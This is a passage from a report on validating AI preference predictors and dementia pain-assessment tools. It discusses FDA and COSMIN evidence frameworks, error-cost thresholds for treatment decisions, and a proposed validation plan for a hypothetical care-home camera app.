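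Small changes in wording, such as a politer prompt, can also change a language model's answer. Earp and colleagues accept this point from a critic and propose testing prompts systematically. If the model predicts different wishes for S when the question is polite than when it is blunt, her doctors should not rely on either prediction.

### Whether a prediction respects the patient

Critics of the population-based version argue that even an accurate prediction can be the wrong basis for a decision. If doctors stop feeding S because most young women would want that, they have not acted on her own reasons. On a strict version of this view, only the values and evidence that S would have considered should count.

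Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet this objection, but Marchegiani argues that it still fails. If S's emails contain her views on tube feeding, her family can read them, and the model is unnecessary. If they do not, the model relies on patterns from other people and presents them as hers, possibly in her writing style. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search S's messages and show her family the relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources.

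The search tool seems a safer first step, because the family can judge each passage for themselves. But the dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which many small clues together support a prediction that none supports alone. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, none of the 20 decisions answered the next question on its own, but the simple model combined them and was right 82% of the time. This result supports personal prediction more than it supports using language models, which gained little from the same decisions. The search tool also needs testing, for example by checking whether relatives predict better after reading the passages it finds.

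Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer another reply in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*. They grant, for the sake of argument, that impersonal evidence has no place in substituted judgement. But they argue that doctors must still often decide what would be in a patient's best interests, especially in intensive care, and that predictors could make those decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent.

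This is a strong reply to the objection about impersonal evidence, since what similar people want is relevant to what would be good for a stranger. But it makes the right test depend on what S's welfare is. Matching the answer she would have given is the right test if her welfare is getting what she wants. If it depends on how her life feels, the tester needs evidence from people living in that condition, and the survey of people with locked-in syndrome suggests that they may rate such a life more highly than outsiders expect.

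### Fitting the decision at the bedside

In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) say that no hospital had adopted preference predictors in routine care eighteen years after they were first proposed. They blame the design more than the ethics or the technology. They think developers have built imitations of advance directives, which give a few general preferences regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved.

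When a patient has a severe brain injury, her doctors may need to know on the first day whether she would accept a week of intensive treatment to see if she improves, and later whether she would accept a particular level of disability. A prediction that she would want CPR answers neither question. Developers of a prediction tool may have to start with a simple question like CPR, which surveys already ask about. But before a hospital used the tool, they would have to test it on the choices its doctors actually face, in the order in which they arise.

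A prediction may also change how the family decides. Earp and colleagues hope that it would relieve relatives who feel solely responsible for a life-or-death choice. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that families and doctors might instead feel morally or even legally bound to follow it when they believe something else would be better for the patient. A trial could give some families a prediction and others none, then ask both groups months later how they felt about the decision. It could also use hypothetical cases with competent volunteers, show their relatives predictions that the researchers know to be wrong, and count how often relatives who had first given the right answer change their minds.

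## Deciding how much evidence a use requires

A hospital could reasonably show a family a prediction that is right 70% of the time as one more thing to consider, but it should not remove a feeding tube because of that prediction. Similarly, a pain score good enough to send a nurse to a resident's room may be far too weak to justify withholding a painkiller from the resident. A tester therefore has to establish how a prediction or score will be used before deciding how much evidence it needs.

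### Writing out the argument

Michael Kane, an American researcher on educational testing, argued that testers can validate only a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not the test in general. The tester first writes down the assumptions that connect the score to the decision, then looks for evidence for each one, paying most attention to the doubtful ones. The FDA cites Kane's work as one basis for its 2025 guidance on outcome measures.

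Suppose a care home gives the woman in the chair no painkiller because she scored 4 on PainChek. That decision relies on at least five assumptions:

1. The app read her face correctly, and the assistant ticked the right signs.
2. Another assistant would have got about the same score.
3. The signs on the list are the ones she would show if she were in pain.
4. Few signs mean little or no pain in someone whose dementia is as advanced as hers.
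5. At that level of pain, a painkiller would do her more harm than good.

A study of agreement between raters supports only the second assumption. Even if each assumption independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were true.

The FDA's guidance lists eight components that such an argument will usually need. The first column of this table paraphrases them, and the other two apply them to the imaginary camera app, which scores five pain-related behaviours while a carer helps a resident to stand. Applying them to the app is an adaptation, because the FDA has separate guidance for measurements made by sensors.

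| FDA component | Assumption for the camera app | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A. This type of measure suits the concept | Residents cannot answer for themselves | Records of attempts to ask them |
| B. It covers all the important parts | The five behaviours are the main ways residents show pain on standing | Interviews with families and nurses |
| C. Staff administer it properly | Carers film the whole movement in good light | Unannounced checks |
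| D. Respondents understand the instructions | Carers know when to film and when to ask the resident instead | Carers explain each step in their own words |
| E. The scoring method is appropriate | Adding up the behaviours gives a meaningful total | The total changes when pain should change |
| F. Other things do not influence the score too much | Fear or a stiff face has little effect | Scores during a face wash, and results by group |
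| G. Measurement error is not too large | Two phones filming the same movement give similar scores | Repeated filming |
| H. The score corresponds to something that matters to patients | More pain-related behaviour means more pain | Tests on residents who can report, and with painkillers |

In its *Public Meeting Discussion Documents* (2025), a draft for discussion only, the FDA breaks these components into smaller claims that a company can test. Under G, for example, patients whose condition is stable should get similar scores on two occasions. For H, before seeing the results, the company predicts how the score will correlate with another measure and which groups of patients will score higher.

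The FDA wants more evidence for the parts of an argument that are more uncertain. For the camera app, H is more uncertain than G, so a developer who spends most of the budget testing G because repeated filming is easy will have too little evidence for H.

The eight components cover only what the score means, which is enough for a drug trial that compares average scores. A care home acts on individual scores, so its argument also depends on the assumptions that the score is accurate enough for the action and that residents are better off when staff use the score.

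### What COSMIN accepts when there is no criterion

Reviewers who compare pain scales often use COSMIN, a set of international standards for judging studies of health measures. For each property, such as reliability, they rate how well a study tested it, from "very good" to "inadequate". The lowest rating on any item becomes the rating for that property, so strengths on other items cannot make up for a serious flaw. Reviewers judge the result separately, so a study rated "very good" can still show that a scale is poor. A reliability coefficient, for example, should usually be at least 0.70.

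COSMIN is designed mainly for questionnaires that patients fill in, and it acknowledges that these rarely have a criterion. Its main exception is a shortened questionnaire, which researchers may test against the full version. By that rule, the six-item PAIC could pass a criterion test because it agrees with the 15-item PAIC, even if both miss the same pain.

In other cases, researchers test hypotheses. Before looking at the data, they predict how strongly the scale will correlate with other measures, which groups will score higher, or how much scores will fall after treatment. The usual rule is that at least 75% of the results should match the predictions.

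Requiring 75% of predictions to hold is sensible when there is no criterion to check a scale against, but it depends on how demanding the predictions are. Suppose a developer predicts that a new pain scale will correlate with PAINAD, correlate with the Abbey scale, rise when staff move a resident, and stay low during a face wash that frightens her but does not hurt. A scale that measured general distress would probably meet the first three predictions and fail the fourth. It would satisfy the 75% rule despite failing the only prediction that separates pain from fear. A tester should name in advance the predictions that would fail if a rival explanation were true, and require the scale to meet those.

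### Two reviews of the same scales

Two reviews that applied COSMIN to dementia pain scales seem to conflict. Smith and Harvey's 2022 review found strong or moderate evidence for several scales. McLennan, Winters and colleagues, whose poster abstract appears in Pagé's *Book of Posters* (2025), identified 26 observational tools and found that most of the studies were low quality. They also found that every tool lacked evidence on content validity (whether the items cover the right things) and structural validity (whether the items fit together as the scoring assumes).

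Part of the difference comes from which tools they looked at. Smith and Harvey searched trial registries for measures that researchers were using in people with dementia, which left nine, and then reviewed 51 papers on those nine. McLennan and colleagues searched for every observational tool and ended up with 111 records. Trial researchers tend to choose established scales, so the shorter list probably left out many of the least tested. Lichtner, Dowding and colleagues (2014), in *Pain assessment for people with dementia*, had already found that reviews mostly compared different sets of tools.

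The rest comes from how Smith and Harvey graded the evidence. One excellent study was enough for "strong", and a tool with many studies could still get "limited" if some properties had poor evidence. These are some of their results:

| Scale | Studies | Agreement between raters | Overall evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algoplus | 1 | 0.81 | Strong |
| DOLOPLUS-2 | 13 | 0.35 to 0.86 | Moderate |
| Checklist of Nonverbal Pain Indicators | 6 | 0.45 to 0.59 | Moderate |
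| PAINAD | 12 | 0.79 to 0.94 | Limited |
| Abbey Pain Scale | 8 | 0.75 to 0.88 | Limited |

A manager who chose by the last column would prefer the Checklist of Nonverbal Pain Indicators to PAINAD, although raters using the Checklist agreed with each other much less. The grades describe the research on each scale and do not rank the scales by accuracy. The only "strong" grade rests on one study in a French hospital, which is little evidence of how that scale would perform in a nursing home in Iowa.

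The reviews agree more in their details than their summaries suggest. Smith and Harvey also rated the evidence on structural validity as doubtful for PAINAD, the Abbey scale and DOLOPLUS-2, and found little good evidence on whether scores respond to treatment. McLennan and colleagues list PAINAD, DOLOPLUS-2 and PACSLAC-II as the three most widely studied tools. One member of that team helped to develop the original PACSLAC, but this is unlikely to have biased a count of studies. Their abstract does not grade each tool, so a buyer would still have to read the studies of residents like their own.

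### Whether using a scale helps anyone

Even an accurate scale may not help patients. In *A Systematic Review Evaluating Pain Assessment Strategies for Patients With Dementia*, Lee, Lo and colleagues (2026) looked for studies of whether dementia pain scales improve care in emergency departments. They read 18 papers in full, and only one qualified, an Australian trial by Fry and colleagues.

That trial randomised eight emergency departments to use either PAINAD or standard pain scales. It included 602 older people with a suspected broken long bone, 45% of whom had dementia.

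| Outcome | PAINAD | Standard scales |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a first painkiller | 83 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Painkiller within an hour | 28% | 32% |
| Median wait, cognitively impaired patients only | 90 minutes | 103 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 13-minute gap in the last row is in the group that PAINAD should help most, but it could easily be due to chance. The trial did not collect patients' reports of their own pain, the outcome Lee and colleagues most wanted. They judged the certainty of the evidence to be very low.

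The choice of patients also limits what the trial can show. Fry and colleagues selected people with broken bones so they could be confident the patients were in pain. But staff already know that a broken hip hurts, so they had little to learn from PAINAD. If patients were waiting for an available doctor or a prescription, no pain scale would have shortened the wait. A resident with a sore gum that nobody has noticed would benefit more from PAINAD.

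*Pain in dementia*, a review article, describes the pain scales used in nursing homes as poorly validated, but reports that pain management improved as soon as homes attempted any systematic assessment with them. That may well be true, but if any scale works, the benefit may come from looking at residents regularly rather than from the scales themselves.

A trial could separate the two explanations by giving some homes a pain scale and asking others to check each resident just as often without one. If both groups found and treated the same amount of pain, homes would need the regular checks but not the scale.

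### Setting a threshold by the cost of error

Once a tester knows roughly how often a score is wrong, the next step is to decide how often is too often. Pauker and Kassirer published a simple rule for this in 1975. Let p be the chance that a resident is in pain, B the benefit of treating real pain, and H the harm of treating someone who is not in pain. Compared with doing nothing, treatment has an expected value of

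p × B − (1 − p) × H.

This is above zero when

p > H ÷ (H + B).

If the benefit of treating real pain (B) is four times the harm of needless treatment (H), the threshold is 20%. Staff should then treat a resident whose chance of pain is above 20%, even if she is probably comfortable.

The rule gives different answers for the tool whose "no pain" results were wrong 13% of the time in the patients it was tested on and 27% of the time in those who needed it. Suppose staff treated 100 residents despite a "no pain" result. At 13%, the rate based on the published accuracy figures, treatment would produce 52 units of benefit (13 × 4) and 87 of harm, so withholding it would be better. At 27%, the rate based on the true figures, treatment would produce 108 units of benefit and 73 of harm, so giving it would be better.

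A tester can also work backwards from an acceptable error rate to the sensitivity the tool needs. With a specificity of 0.9 and 40% of residents in pain, sensitivity must be above 0.66 for fewer than 20% of "no pain" results to be wrong. If 60% are in pain, it must be above 0.85. Sensitivity in people who cannot report is never known exactly, so its lowest plausible value should exceed the required figure.

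H and B depend on the treatment and the person. These values are only illustrations:

| Action | H | B | Act if the chance of pain is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse examines the resident | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Paracetamol | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| An opioid for a frail resident who falls easily | 1 | 1 | 50% |

B has to allow for treatments that fail. If paracetamol relieves only half as much pain as staff expected, B drops from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%.

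The closest published figure for the woman in the chair comes from Mak and colleagues, whose raters used the Abbey scale and recorded some pain in about a quarter of the cases PainChek classed as "none". If the Abbey ratings were right, her chance of pain is above 20%, and her PainChek score of 4 does not justify withholding paracetamol. The Abbey scale may overestimate pain, but her frown and moan are further reasons to doubt that she has none.

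Treating and withholding treatment are also rarely the only options. Suppose a nurse's examination finds all real pain, and the time and disturbance involved count as a loss of 0.2 units. If 13 of 100 residents with "no pain" results are in pain, examining all 100 would gain 52 units and lose 20, a net gain of 32. Withholding treatment without an examination gains nothing. Even if the nurse found only half of the pain, the examinations would still have a net gain of 6 units. So a 13% error rate could justify withholding treatment from everyone, but only where nobody has time to examine them.

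### Whose values set the balance

In philosophy of science, inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. These two errors can do different amounts of harm, so how much evidence to demand depends partly on values. Wandrey's *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness* examines a proposal by the philosopher Jonathan Birch about whose values should count.

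Birch's 2023 proposal concerns patients who seem unaware after a brain injury. Researchers ask the patient to move a hand, for example, while an EEG records brain activity, and software checks the recording for a response. Up to 25% of patients who show no awareness at the bedside respond in these tests. A strict statistical method will miss some of these patients, and doctors might then withdraw life support from a conscious patient too early. A lenient method will find responses that are not there, which might give a family years of false hope.

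Whoever chooses the method therefore makes a value judgement, and Birch objects that the patient may not share it. Birch would replace the software's yes-or-no result with a probability that the patient is aware, which doctors would explain to families in standard language. To calculate this probability, doctors need a prior, the probability they assign before seeing the EEG. Birch would start with the highest realistic estimate of how common hidden awareness is, then adjust it slightly for the doctor's judgement of the case and for which error the patient would have feared more.

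Suppose the prior is 25%, and the patient's EEG result is three times as likely in someone who is responding as in someone who is not. The probability that the patient is responding is then 50%. If the doctor lowers the prior to 15% because the patient would have dreaded false hope, the same result gives a probability of 35%.

Wandrey accepts the move to probabilities but objects to adjusting them for the patient's values. Nobody has a clear rule for how far values may shift a prior before they outweigh the evidence, and experts who disagree about what consciousness requires will also disagree about where that limit lies. The adjustments would also make results harder to compare between patients. The values would usually come from relatives, who wrongly predict about a third of patients' treatment choices. A daughter would also carry a heavier burden if her account of her father's fears changed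 the evidence she then had to use to decide about his life support.

Wandrey proposes that doctors use a standard prior, report how strong the evidence is, and consider the patient's values when deciding what to do. Values still influence the evidence because, as Wandrey acknowledges, starting from the highest realistic estimate already treats missed awareness as the worse error.

The threshold rule gives another reason to prefer Wandrey's version. H and B already reflect a patient's values, so adjusting p for those values counts them twice. Suppose a man dreaded untreated pain so much that B is 9 for him, which puts his threshold at 10%. If the evidence supports an 8% chance that he is in pain, he should not get the drug under the rule. But he would get it if his doctor also raised the 8% to 12% because of the same dread.

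Birch is still right about devices that give only a yes or no, because the manufacturer has set the balance between false positives and false negatives for everyone. A pain app should therefore show the estimated chance of pain and its uncertainty, and let the people treating the resident choose the cut-off. If the woman's daughter says her mother hated feeling drowsy, the doctor can raise H for morphine without changing the pain estimate.

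### What each use needs

The table applies these ideas to four uses of a pain score.

| Use | Evidence needed | Origin of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a closer look | Nurses find enough problems in flagged residents to justify the time, and unflagged residents keep their usual checks | Proposed here |
| Ranking residents by need | A given score means about the same amount of pain in every group on the list | FDA component F, applied here to ranking |
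| Starting treatment | After a high score, the chance of pain is above H ÷ (H + B); a nurse has looked for other causes; and high scorers improve more on the drug than on a placebo | Threshold from Pauker and Kassirer; other causes from Warden and colleagues; placebo test proposed here |
| Withholding treatment | Even at the lowest plausible sensitivity, the chance of pain after a low score is below the threshold, and a trial finds no increase in untreated pain | Threshold from Pauker and Kassirer; the rest proposed here |

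Prompting needs the least evidence because missed pain does the least harm there. When the example tool's sensitivity fell from 0.8 to 0.5, its "no pain" results were wrong twice as often, but the share of its flags that were right fell only from 84% to 77%. A nurse who responds to flags would hardly notice the difference, and the residents the tool missed would be no worse off than without the tool, provided staff kept checking them.

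Ranking can do lasting damage, even though it looks harmless. Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease scores 2 while in severe pain, and a woman with a very expressive face scores 6 with a mild ache. A nurse who works down the list each morning and runs out of time will miss the same man every day.

The accuracy studies of PAINAD, PainChek and the CPOT cannot justify withholding treatment, because they do not show how often each scale is wrong in people who cannot report pain. They counted errors either in people who could report it or by comparing the scale with another.

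### A validation plan for a care-home monitor

This plan is for the imaginary camera app. Its methods draw on the FDA, COSMIN and the studies already described. The sample sizes and limits are this report's proposals, except the 0.70 limit, which comes from COSMIN.

Before anyone collects data, the developer publishes the app's existing construct statement and the results that would stop the project. Under the statement, a high score prompts a nurse to examine the resident, and a low score never justifies withholding pain relief.

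Next, two trained observers separately score films of 200 residents without seeing each other's scores, the app's score or the care notes. Two carers film each movement from different sides to test whether the app's score depends on the angle. Reliability should reach 0.70 in both comparisons. When one observer records a high score, the other should also record a high score at least 70% of the time. The developer publishes the full table of scores.

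The app then needs a test on people who can answer. Carers film 300 residents with mild or moderate dementia as they stand up, and ask each one straight afterwards whether it hurt. They ask again a few minutes later in different words to find out whose answers are stable. If 100 residents report pain and the app flags 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 72% to 88%. The developer reports results for mild and moderate dementia separately, because lower sensitivity in moderate dementia suggests it may be lower still in severe dementia. Relatives' ratings cannot supply the missing evidence for severe dementia, because an app that had learned the relatives' biases would appear accurate when tested against their ratings.

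The treatment test comes closer to the target group because it includes non-verbal residents who have a condition that often hurts, such as hip arthritis, and whose doctors are unsure whether paracetamol helps them. It uses the design that crosses events with drugs. Carers film each resident standing up and having her face washed, in weeks on paracetamol and weeks on a placebo. Paracetamol should lower only the score for standing. If the difference between a resident's paracetamol and placebo scores has a standard deviation of 3 points, a study needs about 71 residents for an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of 1 point.

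The developer also rules out using the app on residents with facial paralysis or Parkinson's disease until someone has tested it on them. For other groups, such as residents with dark skin or those who wear an oxygen mask, the developer reports sensitivity separately, along with the number of people it was measured on. The number matters because even if the app flagged all 20 residents in pain in one group, it could still be missing up to 14% of such residents.

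The app goes into a trial of whether it helps only after this. The FDA similarly advises companies not to use a new measure for the first time in the trial that decides a drug's approval, because they may find out too late that it does not work. The developer randomises care homes to receive either the app's prompts or the same number of prompts about residents chosen at random. The main outcome is the number of treatable causes of pain, such as fractures, dental abscesses or pressure sores, that nurses find. A dentist or an X-ray can confirm many of these, so the trial does not depend on another pain scale. The researchers also record falls and drowsiness, in case the prompts lead to too much medication.

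| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity is more than 10 points lower in moderate dementia than in mild dementia | Stop, because the app may miss far more pain in severe dementia |
| Face washing raises the score as much as standing does | Stop, or rename it a distress score and start again |
| Paracetamol lowers the score no more than a placebo | Pause, and repeat the test in residents with stronger evidence of treatable pain |
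| Random prompts find as many treatable causes as the app does | Do not deploy the app, because random checks are cheaper |
| Staff give unflagged residents less pain relief than before | Stop at once, because staff are treating low scores as proof of comfort |

If the app passes, checks on it continue for as long as homes use it. Every three months, a nurse examines 60 residents the app did not flag and some it did, without knowing which are which. If 13% of unflagged residents are in pain, she should find about 8 among the 60, and if 27% are, about 16. She will miss some pain, so her count is a minimum.

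Software updates need their own check. The FDA warns that changing a questionnaire's recall period from one day to seven may in effect create a new measure, and retraining a model could change a score at least as much. The developer keeps a library of films, with the families' permission, and runs each new version of the software on these films before release. If the scores of more than 5% of the films cross the cut-off in either direction, the developer repeats the test on residents who can report.
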